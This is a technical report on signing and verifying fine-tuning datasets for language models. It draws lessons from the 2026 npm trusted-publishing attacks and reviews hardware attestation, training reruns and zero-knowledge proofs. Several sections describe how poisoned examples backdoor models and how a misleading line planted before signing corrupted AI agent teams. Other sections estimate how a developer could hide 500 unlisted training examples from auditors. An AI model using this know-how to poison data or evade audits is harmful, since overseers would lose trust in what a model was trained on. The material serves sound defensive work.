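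AI companies may be signing their private fine-tuning data without announcing it, so public examples could understate the practice. Signing is far from universal even in software, where *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) counted signatures on 17.6% of 5.9 billion recorded code changes. Only 0.02% of the signed changes used Sigstore or similar certificates. Sigstore is more common for finished files, and the *Sigstore Rekor subject-digest bloom filter* lists about 8.2 million distinct digests from Sigstore's public log as of August 2026. A digest does not show whether the file is a dataset, so nobody can count the signed datasets from that list.

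### Stolen identities, false statements and skipped checks

Short-lived keys are little help if an attacker takes over the vendor's account or the automated job that signs its deliveries, because Sigstore will issue the attacker a valid certificate. Attackers have already distributed malicious code in signed software packages, including in 2026 on npm, a registry of JavaScript code. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation for the OMS tool, advises signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity. This works only if the vendor checks the log before the developer trains on the data. The developer could hold each delivery for a few days to give the vendor time to notice.

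The protection that signing provides also depends on who signs. In the Kaggle prototype, the hub confirms the uploader's identity and signs on the uploader's behalf. This is convenient, and it stops outsiders from altering a model unnoticed after the upload. But an intruder who controlled the hub could sign a poisoned file in any user's name. CoSAI writes that signing completely removes the risk of a malicious distributor, but this is true only when producers sign before they upload.

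Even the right signer can unknowingly sign something false. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested this with teams of AI agents, in which a coordinating agent extracted the requirements for a task, signed them and passed them to the others. When the researchers planted a misleading line in the text before the signing, unsafe outcomes with one model, gpt-oss-20b, rose from 11.1% to 63.9%. All the signatures were valid, but the requirements they covered were corrupted. *Signed but Not Safe* concludes that somebody must check the requirements before the agent signs them. Similarly, the filter job will sign whatever file it receives unless it first verifies the vendor's signature.

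A dishonest signer is harder to deal with, although rerunning the step can expose some lies. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines quantized models, which are compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Often the original developer signs the full model and somebody else compresses it. That person could add a backdoor and sign the result with a valid signature. The remedy is to compress the original again and compare the two files, but none of the 198 popular repositories in the study recorded enough detail for an exact repeat. After working out two missing settings for four of them, the researchers reproduced seven of eight compressed files bit for bit.

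A filter with fixed rules is much easier to repeat, so an independent machine could rerun it and sign a second statement. Nobody can rerun the work of the vendor's annotators, so for that step the developer has to rely on audits and the vendor's reputation.

Signatures don't help if nobody checks them or if the checks are too loose. IBM's instructions tell users to name the exact identity that should have signed the model. A script that checked only for a valid signature would accept a stranger's, because anyone with an email account can get a Sigstore certificate. Hubs also display a "signed" badge, which reassures users but doesn't verify the copy on their own machines. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites studies in which developers' adoption of signing depended strongly on how well it fit into their existing work.

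The surest way to get people to run a check is to make the job fail without it. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a tool that automatically validates signed models on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. A developer could set up a similar check for the folder that holds the training data. The developer would then have to limit who can switch the check off, because an engineer facing a deadline will be tempted to do so when a signature fails.

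## How signed software was compromised and what differs for data

Two attacks on npm in 2026 showed that a malicious file can pass every signature check. On 11 May an attacker published harmful versions of packages from TanStack, a family of open-source tools for building websites. On 1 June the same thing happened to packages from the software company Red Hat. All of these versions carried provenance that was both valid and accurate.

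Both attacks used trusted publishing, a feature that lets a project publish on npm without storing a long-lived password or key. The project's owner tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow (a script GitHub runs automatically) may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived token that proves its identity. npm accepts the release based on that token, and the release gets a SLSA attestation with a Sigstore signature.

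### TanStack: an accurate record of a hijacked job

The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes, according to traeai's *Postmortem*, a copy of the report that TanStack's Tanner Linsley wrote the same day. Each version searched the machines of people who installed it for passwords and access tokens, then used any it found to infect other packages. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral, according to the SLSA project's analysis (SLSA, 2026).

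The attacker could publish without a maintainer's password because GitHub let the job that tested outsiders' proposed changes share a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published releases. The attacker proposed a change that left malicious files in the cache. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, harmless change, which started the release job. The job loaded the malicious files, and the attacker's code used the job's token to publish.

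The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, as well as GitHub's own build machines. npm's identity check passed and the signatures were valid. A user who required that exact repository, workflow and branch would also have accepted the packages.

Nobody checked whether the release job had succeeded. The malicious code broke the project's tests, so the job skipped its publishing step and reported a failure, yet new packages appeared on npm. This happened twice within minutes. SLSA notes that the standard tools for checking provenance ignore a job's outcome, and that an alert for releases from failed jobs would have exposed the attack within minutes. But Linsley considers the broken tests lucky. A more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

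TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher less than half an hour after the last malicious release. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, credits an automated scanner at the security company StepSecurity with detecting the attack. One malicious version had clear anomalies that a scanner could detect. It was 3.7 times the size of a clean version and contained a 2.3-megabyte file missing from the package's own list of contents.

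Kurmi also reported that the packages had reached SLSA Build Level 3, but SLSA disputes this. npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. Level 3 requires a platform to isolate jobs from each other, which includes stopping one job from planting files in another's cache. This requirement matters for data because data platforms use caches heavily. If the developer's filter job reused cached files from engineers' experiments, its signed statements would have the same weakness.

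### Red Hat: a branch name that nobody checked

The attack on Red Hat affected 32 packages with about 80,000 combined weekly downloads, according to Wiz's *Miasma* (2026). SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* lists 96 malicious versions. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a GitHub account that an attacker took over on 29 May through a malicious code editor extension. The packages are parts of a web console, and Red Hat found no product that shipped with a malicious version.

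The attacker could not use the stolen account to publish by the normal route, because changes to the main branch, the official version of the code, had to be reviewed. Instead, the attacker created temporary branches, or side copies for unfinished work, and added a publishing workflow to each with the same filename as the real one. BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) describes nine recovered branches, which had existed for between 1 and 73 seconds. npm accepted the packages because the repository and filename matched those that Red Hat had registered.

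SafeDep put the attestations of two consecutive versions of one package side by side.

| Field in the attestation | Version 4.0.3 (clean) | Version 4.0.4 (malicious) |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | RedHatInsights/javascript-clients | RedHatInsights/javascript-clients |
| Workflow file | ci.yml | ci.yml |
| Branch | main | oidc-4d5900f3 |

Anyone could have read that last row from the moment of release, but neither npm nor the checks that users normally run had a rule about branches. npm's command for verifying signatures reports the malicious versions as verified because it tests whether the attestation is genuine and doesn't compare the branch with an expected one.

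Red Hat could have limited publishing to a protected branch through an optional GitHub setting. BoostSecurity Labs infers from the attacker's success that the company had not turned it on, but puts most of the blame on the default. Blaming the default seems right, since a maintainer who had set up trusted publishing and required reviews on the main branch could reasonably have thought that the reviews covered releases. PyPI, the main registry for Python code, has the same default. A higher SLSA level probably wouldn't have helped, because the attacker ran a new job rather than interfering with someone else's.

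Outsiders noticed this attack too. BoostSecurity Labs credits StepSecurity with the disclosure, and Wiz was updating its report by 13:00 UTC, about two hours after the first malicious release. The stolen account still stayed active for about nine and a half hours in all, and kept pushing malicious files to other branches after npm had begun removing packages.

### A policy for the example dataset

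The developer's pipeline could have the same gap. Suppose an intruder takes over the account of an engineer who works on the data. The engineer can't change the approved filter without a review but can run draft versions of it. The intruder makes a draft called filter-job, which filters the data as usual and then rewrites 200 examples. The data platform signs an accurate statement that filter-job ran and produced a file with a certain digest. If the admission gate checks only that the statement has a valid signature and names filter-job, it will admit the file.

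To stop this, the developer must write down in advance which source, step and approver are acceptable, and the gate must check every statement against that policy. Two later npm incidents show how exact the policy needs to be.

A rule that accepts only the main branch would have stopped the Red Hat attack, but not an attack in September. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that someone used a maintainer's account for 105 minutes to publish a malicious version of a small package. The account could change the main branch directly, so the attestation named the right repository, workflow and branch, along with the attacker's change. The policy therefore also needs an approver, preferably someone other than the person who started the job. npm has offered a similar option since May, according to its owner, GitHub. Maintainers can make each release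 wait until one of them approves it with a second login factor. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that they can now approve a release only after a malware scan. For data, the approver could wait for the results of a content check.

*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describes how npm identified trusted repositories by name rather than by the permanent number GitHub gives each one. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, a stranger could often register the old name and publish with valid provenance. The flaw affected more than 1,500 packages. GitHub has since shipped fixes, and nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw. Because account names and web domains can lapse, a dataset policy should identify the vendor by something a stranger can't later register.

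For the filtered file in the example, the policy might look like this.

| Field | What the policy accepts | Attack with the same weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The vendor's delivery account, by its permanent number, and the digest beginning e05d | The abandoned repository names |
| Step | Filter code with the digest beginning 4a90, from the protected branch, with the similarity limit at 0.9 | Red Hat |
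| Outcome | The job finished and every stage succeeded | TanStack |
| Approver | One of two named data leads, who did not start the job and confirmed with a second factor | The September attack |

The intruder's draft fails on the second row because its code has a different digest and came from an unprotected branch. The gate quarantines the file even though every signature on it is valid.

A complete policy would also help. For each field that a statement can contain, the developer should list the acceptable values or explicitly write "any", and the gate should quarantine a statement with a field that the policy doesn't mention. Someone would then have had to decide whether to let every branch publish Red Hat's packages, and few people would have allowed it.

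A policy this strict will get in the way of ordinary work, since engineers run draft filters all day. The developer can allow draft filters as long as their output can't reach the folder the training job reads.

### SolarWinds and xz

Two older attacks would have passed even this policy. In 2020, attackers who had broken into SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, planted a program on the system that built its Orion product. During each build, the program replaced a source file with a malicious version, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result and shipped it as a normal update, which up to 18,000 customers installed. The code in the company's repository was clean, so reviewing it could not reveal the attack, which went unnoticed for about nine months.

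An intruder with the same access to the data platform could rewrite examples in memory while the approved filter was running. The statement would still list the right source, code and approver, and the counts would add up. The best defence is to rerun the filter on a separate machine and compare the outputs.

The attacker who compromised xz, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, was a trusted contributor. Under the name Jia Tan, the attacker spent more than two years making useful changes, became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 released two versions with a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating logins that took half a second too long. Part of the backdoor was in compressed test files, which people don't read the way they read code. A fine-tuning dataset is more like those test files than the code around them, because it is large and nobody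 reads it line by line.

The equivalent for data would be a vendor's project lead, or the maintainer of a popular public dataset, who slips in 200 bad examples after years of honest work. The policy would list this person as an approver, so checking for approval would not catch the attack. Rerunning the filter would not help either, because the examples were already bad when they arrived. Requiring a second approver makes such an attack harder, but only if the second person looks at the examples.

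### Software and data compared

| | Software | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Review by people | Colleagues can read each change, often a few lines long | A delivery brings thousands of new examples at once |
| Reproducible builds | A separate machine can often rebuild a program and compare the result | Possible for fixed filters and mixing, partly for model-written text, not for human work |
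| Dependency lists | Common; a project's install records list exact package versions | Rare, and a source's name can disappear when someone mixes or rewords the data |
| Notices and recalls | Public databases of flaws; registries can withdraw packages | No established equivalent |
| Harm visible on inspection | Often, to a scanner or in a test run | An altered example can look like any other |
| Removal after use | Delete the package and replace any stolen passwords | Deleting the data leaves the trained model as it was |

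Review is more useful for software than for data because most software changes are small. It worked at Red Hat, where the attacker had to bypass it. The vendor's first delivery of 30,000 examples is entirely new, so there is no earlier version to compare it with. Later edits to the same dataset are more like software changes, since a colleague can read just the changed examples.

Independent rebuilding also partly applies to data. SLSA recommends "rebuilders", outside parties that compile a program from the same source on their own machines. A poisoned cache at the original project would not affect them, so their copy would differ from the malicious one. The same check works for filters with fixed rules, but human-written examples have no earlier source to rebuild from.

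Software's advantage is largest after someone discovers an attack. *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of software flaws, shows that a public advisory with a standard identifier and a severity score was out within five hours of the first malicious TanStack release. Projects that use npm packages usually keep a lockfile, a list of the exact versions they installed. SafeDep published a form that let Red Hat's users check a lockfile against all 96 bad versions. Nobody could offer such a form for a poisoned dataset today, because most models on Hugging Face don't name their training datasets. Even a developer with good records might miss the warning if its vendor had bought the examples elsewhere and reworded them, since the digests would no longer match.

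The system for software also has gaps in how it warns users and withdraws malicious packages. Mascellino reports that eleven days after the September attack, neither the maintainer nor the main public databases had issued a warning. TanStack couldn't withdraw most of its malicious versions because npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that other packages depend on. It had to wait for npm's staff to remove them, and people could still install the malware in the meantime.

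The comparison with software is most misleading about detection. Outsiders caught the TanStack and Red Hat attacks within minutes or hours, for reasons that mostly don't apply to data. The packages were public, and security companies automatically scan new releases on npm. The malware was also easy to notice. In one Red Hat package, the main file grew from 8 kilobytes to more than 4 megabytes. The malware ran as soon as someone installed it, so a test on an isolated machine would show it contacting outside servers. The developer's 30,000 examples come from a private vendor, and outsiders never see them. Any malicious examples have no effect until someone trains a model on them, and even then the model may behave normally until it encounters a trigger.

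Some advice for software works less well for data. GitHub says that since July, Dependabot, its tool for updating packages, has waited until a release is at least three days old so that others have time to find any malware. Waiting helps much less with a private dataset because nobody else is examining it. It might help with a popular public dataset if security companies scanned such datasets as closely as they scan npm.

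The damage is hard to undo in both cases, for different reasons. Deleting a malicious package doesn't bring back the passwords it stole, and Linsley told everyone who had installed a bad version to replace their passwords. The TanStack attack led to a ransom incident at one user, the monitoring company Grafana Labs. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes an internal investigation that lasted until 27 May and an audit by an outside firm, although the intruder never got into customers' production systems. A poisoned dataset damages the model itself, and further training on clean examples may not repair it, so the developer would have to return to the model from before the fine-tuning and retrain without the bad data. Grafana could not fully undo the harm from its breach, but a developer who retrains this way before releasing the model can.

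A dataset also has the advantage, not shown in the table, of needing no security updates. Software users have to keep installing new versions because old ones have security holes, and attackers rely on that habit. But once the developer has inspected the 45,600 examples and recorded their digest, it can use the same file for years and reject any other.

The comparison between software and data mostly holds for the parts of the pipeline that are software, including storage, filters, mixing and the job that starts training. The Red Hat lesson applies to these almost unchanged, because a gate compares the fields of a statement the same way whatever the file contains. The comparison fails for the training examples, because software's defences depend on somebody recognising the harm when they see it.

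### Whether provenance failed

Several security writers concluded from the two attacks that provenance doesn't work. Endor Labs, a security company, wrote that provenance "failed to protect users" because it doesn't show that anyone authorised the job or that the job ran on a protected branch. The newsletter Patch Day Alert argued that provenance can make an attack worse, since people and automated policies give a signed package less scrutiny than an unsigned one.

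The SLSA project replies that the attestations did what the standard requires. They recorded what the build system observed, and whoever uses the package must decide whether that was good enough. The project has an obvious interest in this answer, but the evidence mostly supports it. Checking for provenance also catches cruder attacks. AutoDoc Security Notes' *Last week I told you to check provenance* describes the compromise of Axios, another npm package, where the attacker used a stolen token to upload malicious versions by hand. Unlike regular Axios releases, those versions had no provenance, so a simple check would have caught them.

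The records helped investigators too. SafeDep read the attestations to work out how the Red Hat attack had happened. The attacker had deleted the branches by then, and npm later deleted the packages, but BoostSecurity Labs could still find the branch names in Sigstore's public log. An attacker can't delete entries from that log, whereas an ordinary server log might not have survived.

Still, a system that "worked as specified" did not protect anyone who installed the malware after running the recommended check. Many users had understood that signed packages were safe, and npm's defaults and verification command did little to correct that impression. Similar attacks have continued. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more malicious versions of a package, all with valid provenance.

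SLSA's reply is also weaker for data than for software. Investigators read the attestations only after a scanner or a researcher had found malware. A poisoned dataset might never be detected, and then nobody would go back to the records. Developers therefore have to use a dataset's provenance mainly to decide whether to train on it, so the policy for that decision matters more than it does for software. Patch Day Alert's warning also applies to data. A developer can reasonably inspect data more closely when the provenance is missing, but shouldn't inspect it any less because the signatures are valid.

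## Showing that a model was trained on the attested data

The developer of the coding assistant can sign all 50,000 examples, log the signature, pass the admission gate and then train on a different file. Every signature would stay valid, because the signatures cover the dataset and nothing in the finished model links it to that dataset.

Examining a model rarely shows whether it was trained on the attested data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cites research finding that tests on a finished model can't reliably confirm or rule out that a given example was in its training data. Even a reliable test would need the example, which an outsider looking for hidden data doesn't have. The evidence therefore has to come from the training run. It can be a statement signed by the hardware, a record that lets someone else rerun the training, or a mathematical proof.

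All three approaches work best if the developer first commits to the data by publishing a digest or Merkle root of the dataset, along with digests of the base model and the training code. A useful test is whether an auditor would then notice a run that used the 50,000 listed examples plus 500 unlisted ones, assuming for simplicity that the filter drops nothing. Those 500 are five times as many as it took to corrupt the shop agent in Boisvert and colleagues' experiment.

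### Hardware that signs what it ran

A trusted execution environment isolates a program and its data inside a processor, so even the machine's administrators can't read or change them while the program runs. The processor also computes a digest of the program, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that traces to the chip's manufacturer. An auditor can remotely check the signature and compare the measurement with the digest of the approved training code. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), the protection holds even if an attacker controls the operating system.

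The auditor has to trust the hardware manufacturer, and someone has to read the training code. If the approved script downloads another 500 examples halfway through training, its measurement will still match and the hardware will still sign the attestation.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system built at Intel Labs that applies this to a whole pipeline. For the coding assistant, it would work as follows.

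1. A client program hashes everything that enters the training job, including the dataset, the base model and the settings. It compares these digests with the known good values in a transparency log.
2. The client checks the protected environment, then the job runs inside it. The client records changes to the weights and settings along the way.
3. When the job ends, the client hashes the new model. It signs a record of the inputs, the output and the system with a key from the protected environment.
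4. The record includes the digest of each input's own attestation. An auditor who starts from the finished model can therefore trace it back through mixing and filtering to the vendor's delivery.
5. The record goes into a log based on Sigstore's. A verification service checks the signatures and digests, then the hardware evidence, then the chain, as far back as the auditor's policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on two small fine-tuning jobs. One used BERT, an early language model, and the other used versions of a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance, based on Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B. Atlas slowed training by less than 8% in every test, mainly because writing the records took time. They call these results preliminary and plan more extensive benchmarks. They also cite earlier work in which protected processors slowed models such as Llama 2 by less than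 10%.

The reranker job ran on Intel Xeon processors, but most developers fine-tune on GPUs. The 8% overhead is relative to the same processor without protection, and a developer who gave up GPUs to get the protection would lose far more time. Spoczynski and colleagues name weak support for attesting GPUs and other accelerators as a gap. They leave training across several protected machines to future work because the machines would have to verify each other.

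### Security chips and confidential GPUs

An earlier prototype, AICert, avoided the GPU problem by using a simpler device, the Trusted Platform Module, which is a security chip found in most servers. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute built with the startup Mithril Security. When the machine starts, it records digests of its firmware and system files in the chip. The chip then ties the training code and data to the resulting weights in a signed certificate. This works on a machine with GPUs because the chip only has to record which software controls them.

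However, the chip doesn't isolate the training job, so someone who breaks into the machine after it has started might alter the job without changing the recorded digests. AICert also ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the auditor has to trust Microsoft. It worked only with data that was publicly available online, and nobody outside the project had audited it. AICert doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors, since the listed data could contain one. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they later acknowledge that the project does not yet detect poisoned datasets.

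GPUs with their own protected mode would be a better solution. NVIDIA introduced one with its H100 chip, but adoption has been slow. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes protected GPUs as still emerging, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (September 2026) says that most widely available protected environments are in ordinary processors, where training a large model is often impractical. *PAL*M* (2026) presents a system that covers processors and GPUs together. The system tracks the dataset with a hash that does not depend on the order of the examples, much as Sentry does.

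The hardware also has to resist physical tampering by its owner. *PAL*M* cites TEE.fail, an attack that broke protected environments with a device placed on the connection between the processor and its memory. Atlas excludes physical attacks from its scope. Such attacks matter a great deal if the auditor suspects the developer, since a developer who owns the machines can open them. The evidence is much stronger if the job runs in the data centre of a cloud company with no stake in the result.

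### Rerunning part of the training

Someone who doesn't want to rely on special hardware can repeat the training instead. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes a way to check whether developers of large models follow rules, calls the records this requires a "training transcript". A transcript contains the data in the order used for training, the settings, and checkpoints saved during training. According to the paper, a full rerun is unworkable because it would cost as much as the original training, and a dishonest developer might construct a fake transcript that ends in the same weights.

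*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a scheme that makes fake transcripts harder to produce. The developer hashes every example and uses the combined result to set the order of training. Changing a single bit of one example completely changes the order, so a developer can't invent a dataset to fit finished checkpoints.

They also found a cheap way to check that the model really trained on the listed examples. Models briefly memorise what they have just seen, so the team compared how badly the model predicted each example (its loss) with how badly it predicted unseen text:

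memorisation = average loss on unseen examples − loss on this example

This value should jump at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the example. On a 1% sample of the data, the new tests use 1.3% as much computing as the training. The verifier then reruns any suspicious segments, which takes additional computing.

The team tried several attacks on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. In one attack, they secretly added data to a single segment, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% more from GitHub. The memorisation test didn't detect the addition, because the model had learned all the listed examples and the verifier couldn't test the others. But the weights had changed unusually much in that segment, and rerunning it exposed the addition. Choi and colleagues warn that their methods would miss a modest amount of data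 added to a few segments, and so can't yet detect backdoors. The verifier must also be trustworthy, since it has access to the data and the weights.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every update instead of saving occasional checkpoints. Each entry contains a digest of the batch (the group of examples used in that update) and short fingerprints of the model's state before and after. The entries form a signed chain, and the system replays randomly selected updates to check that the recorded batch produces the recorded change. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. An auditor can use the record to check whether a particular example was in the training data without learning how the developer trains its models.

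The weak point is the program that signs the entries, because it runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the developer can't extract or alter it. Scrambling may be enough to keep researchers honest on a public leaderboard, which is one of Liu and Sharma's aims. Relying on it seems risky when the developer has full control of the machine and a strong reason to cheat.

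### Why two honest runs can differ

A rerun can give a slightly different model even if nobody cheated, because computers round the result of each calculation and the order of calculations can therefore change the answer. In a common 32-bit number format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A GPU splits long sums into many parts and adds them in an order that depends on the hardware, so results from two types of GPU can differ in the last digits. These differences carry over into every later step.

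The verifier therefore has to accept results that are close but not identical. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that a dishonest provider might hide harmful changes within this margin.

The problem is smaller for an auditor who can use the same equipment. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that with careful settings, training is repeatable on the same platform and software version, but generally not across different GPU types or versions. *Hawkeye* reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA GPUs exactly on ordinary processors, provided the auditor knows which GPU was used. It succeeded in every test on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. Matrix multiplication is most, but not all, of the computation in training.

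Exact reproduction would help with schemes that combine protected hardware with reruns. *Trusting What You Cannot See* proposes one such scheme, AFTune. The provider fine-tunes the model at full speed on ordinary GPUs and, during the run, sends the client digests of the intermediate states. A protected environment on an ordinary processor later repeats parts of the run, so the client gets evidence about the training without seeing the model's weights.

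Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn (*OPEN-1B*, 2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters using operations that give identical results on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. The software always adds numbers in the same order and applies the same rounding rules. It also derives each random number from a seed and a position, so the result doesn't depend on how many GPUs share the work. These constraints make training somewhat slower. The team published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and wants many volunteers to check individual steps until the whole run has been checked.

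That run was pretraining, which one auditor could not realistically repeat in full. Fine-tuning on 50,000 examples is a much smaller job, so the usual objection to a full rerun is much weaker.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball, and her colour-blind friend Ben thinks they are identical. Ben puts them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

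For fine-tuning, the developer would prove that it knows a set of examples with a certain Merkle root, and that training a certain base model on them by certain rules gives the released model. Software translates this claim into a huge number of equations, and the developer computes a short proof that all of them hold. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the data or trusting the developer's machines. However, making the proof takes a lot of computing. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and consider such methods usually too slow to be practical.

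*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reduces the work by proving only the training of LoRA adapters, small add-ons to a model whose other weights stay fixed. For each training step, the proof shows that every example in the batch belongs to the committed dataset and that the update followed the declared rules. The software then combines the proofs for all steps into one.

| | Smaller adapter (rank 8) | Larger adapter (rank 16) |
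|---|---|---|
| Time to prove one step | 16.8 seconds | 31.2 seconds |
| Time to check the final proof | 181 milliseconds | 183 milliseconds |
| Proving time for 50,000 examples in batches of 64 | About 3.6 hours | About 6.8 hours |

The last row is calculated from the times per step. The final proof is about 4.1 megabytes. The proof requires simplified arithmetic, which increases the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) by 2% to 3%.

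These times would make proofs practical for the coding assistant, but they are hard to interpret because *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* does not name the base model or give its size. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) lists a proving time of 620 seconds for zkLLM, which proves that a language model has computed an answer correctly and is meant for models such as LLaMA-7B. A training step takes more computation than producing an answer, so a time of 16.8 seconds suggests a much smaller model.

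ZKPROV is faster because it proves much less. For example, a hospital signs a description of an approved dataset, including the root of a hash tree over the records. A company fine-tunes a model and subtracts the old weights from the new ones. It multiplies each weight change by a number derived from the signed description and adds up the results for each layer. The proof shows that the hospital's signature is valid, that the company did the subtraction and the sums correctly, and that the proof belongs to a particular question and answer.

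ZKPROV does not prove the training steps, which Namazi and colleagues present as a deliberate compromise. They still claim a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its final state without the approved data. The proof doesn't seem to support this, because the company could calculate the same kind of sum for any weight changes, including those from training on a completely different dataset. The formal definition of a successful forgery covers only a company that uses a description the hospital never signed, so it excludes a company that has a signed description but ignores the data.

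The team tested ZKPROV on Llama-3.1-8B, which they had fine-tuned on 800 medical examples. Generating a proof for 32 layers took 1.45 seconds on a MacBook Air, and verifying it took 1.06 seconds. But another table gives a proving time of 122 seconds, and the times for 8, 16 and 32 layers are identical to those for one, two and three datasets. At least some of these figures are probably wrong. The paper doesn't report the size of the proof.

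### Five hundred unlisted examples

The table shows what each method would probably do if the run included the 500 extra examples.

| Method | Would it reveal them? | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Yes | The approved code reads only listed inputs, the protection covers the GPU, and nobody has broken the hardware |
| AICert | Yes | The approved code reads only listed inputs, and nobody tampers with the machine after it starts |
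| Transcript with a partial rerun | Probably not | The auditor would have to rerun the right segment and see a difference larger than the usual noise |
| Liu and Sharma's record of updates | Perhaps | The signing program is intact, and the replays include a falsified update |
| Full rerun with exact results | Yes | The auditor can see the data and has suitable hardware or software |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Yes | The proof system is sound, and its approximations leave no room for hidden changes |
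| ZKPROV | No | |

The hardware methods detect the 500 examples if someone adds them to the training file, because the file's digest no longer matches. If the training script fetches them from elsewhere, only a person who reads the script will notice, so the job should have no network access and no way to open other files.

The developer could also train on the 500 examples outside the attested run. If this happens afterwards, the released model won't match the digest in the attestation. If it happens beforehand, the base model won't match its published digest. An auditor must therefore check both models against their digests. A customer who can only send prompts to the developer's server can't do this, and would need separate evidence of which model is answering.

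For a partial rerun, suppose the job takes 1,000 steps of 50 examples each and saves a checkpoint after every 50 steps, dividing the run into 20 segments. If the developer puts all 500 extra examples in one segment, an auditor who reruns two segments at random has a 10% chance of picking it. If the developer spreads them evenly, each segment gets 25, which adds 1% to its data. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested was 5%, and it was a different kind of text.

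If replaying a step gave exact results, spreading the hidden training across many steps would be pointless, because even one extra example would change some of the digits. The developer would then do best to put all the hidden training between two recorded steps. An auditor who replayed 100 of the 1,000 steps at random would again have a 10% chance of finding it. The auditor can improve those odds by always replaying the steps in which the weights moved furthest, since 500 extra examples would probably cause an unusually large jump.

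*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* makes it harder for a developer to train on unlisted examples undetected. An unlisted example has no path to the published Merkle root, so the developer can't produce a valid proof for any step that uses it. But the proof accepts small errors from its simplified arithmetic, and a developer might be able to hide changes within them, as with the noise in a rerun.

For a job of this size, a full rerun is probably the best choice if the auditor may see the data. The auditor can rent the same type of GPU, install the same software and compare the final digests, without trusting the developer's hardware or a new proof system. If the vendor's contract forbids sharing the data, a protected environment at an independent cloud company is the most practical alternative today, as long as the job fits on hardware that supports it.

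## What it costs developers and what the law already asks

Nearly all the cost of a provenance regime is people's time. A computer can hash, sign and log 50,000 examples for less than a dollar, but people have to set up the software, audit the vendor and deal with data that fail the check.

### An estimate for 50,000 examples and for 50 million

The table estimates the first year's costs for the coding assistant's dataset and for one a thousand times larger. The hashing speed, about 0.33 gigabytes a second, comes from Gan and Ghodsi's measurements on an ordinary processor. The other inputs are assumptions, which a developer can replace with its own wages and prices.

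| Item | 50,000 examples | 50 million examples | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing | 5 seconds | 80 minutes | 4 kilobytes per example, eight passes over the data |
| Storage for a year | $0.20 | $200 | Three copies of each example and 1 kilobyte of records, at 30 cents per gigabyte |
| Signing and logging | No fee | No fee | Sigstore's public service |
| Engineering | $16,000 | $300,000 | 160 and 3,000 hours, at $100 an hour |
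| Supplier audits | $4,000 | $160,000 | 1 and 40 suppliers, 40 hours each, at $100 an hour |
| Reading quarantined examples | $670 | $670,000 | 2% of examples, one minute each, at $40 an hour |
| Total | About $20,700 | About $1.13 million | |

The first three rows are automated work and add little to the total at either size, so a much faster checker such as Sentry would save only minutes. Producing evidence from the training run would take additional computing time. In tests, Atlas slowed training by less than 8%, while a zero-knowledge proof could take hours of computing.

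The cost of engineering depends mostly on how complicated the pipeline is, and the cost of audits depends on the number of suppliers. Only the cost of reading grows in proportion to the amount of data, so it is the smallest labor cost for the small dataset and the largest for the big one.

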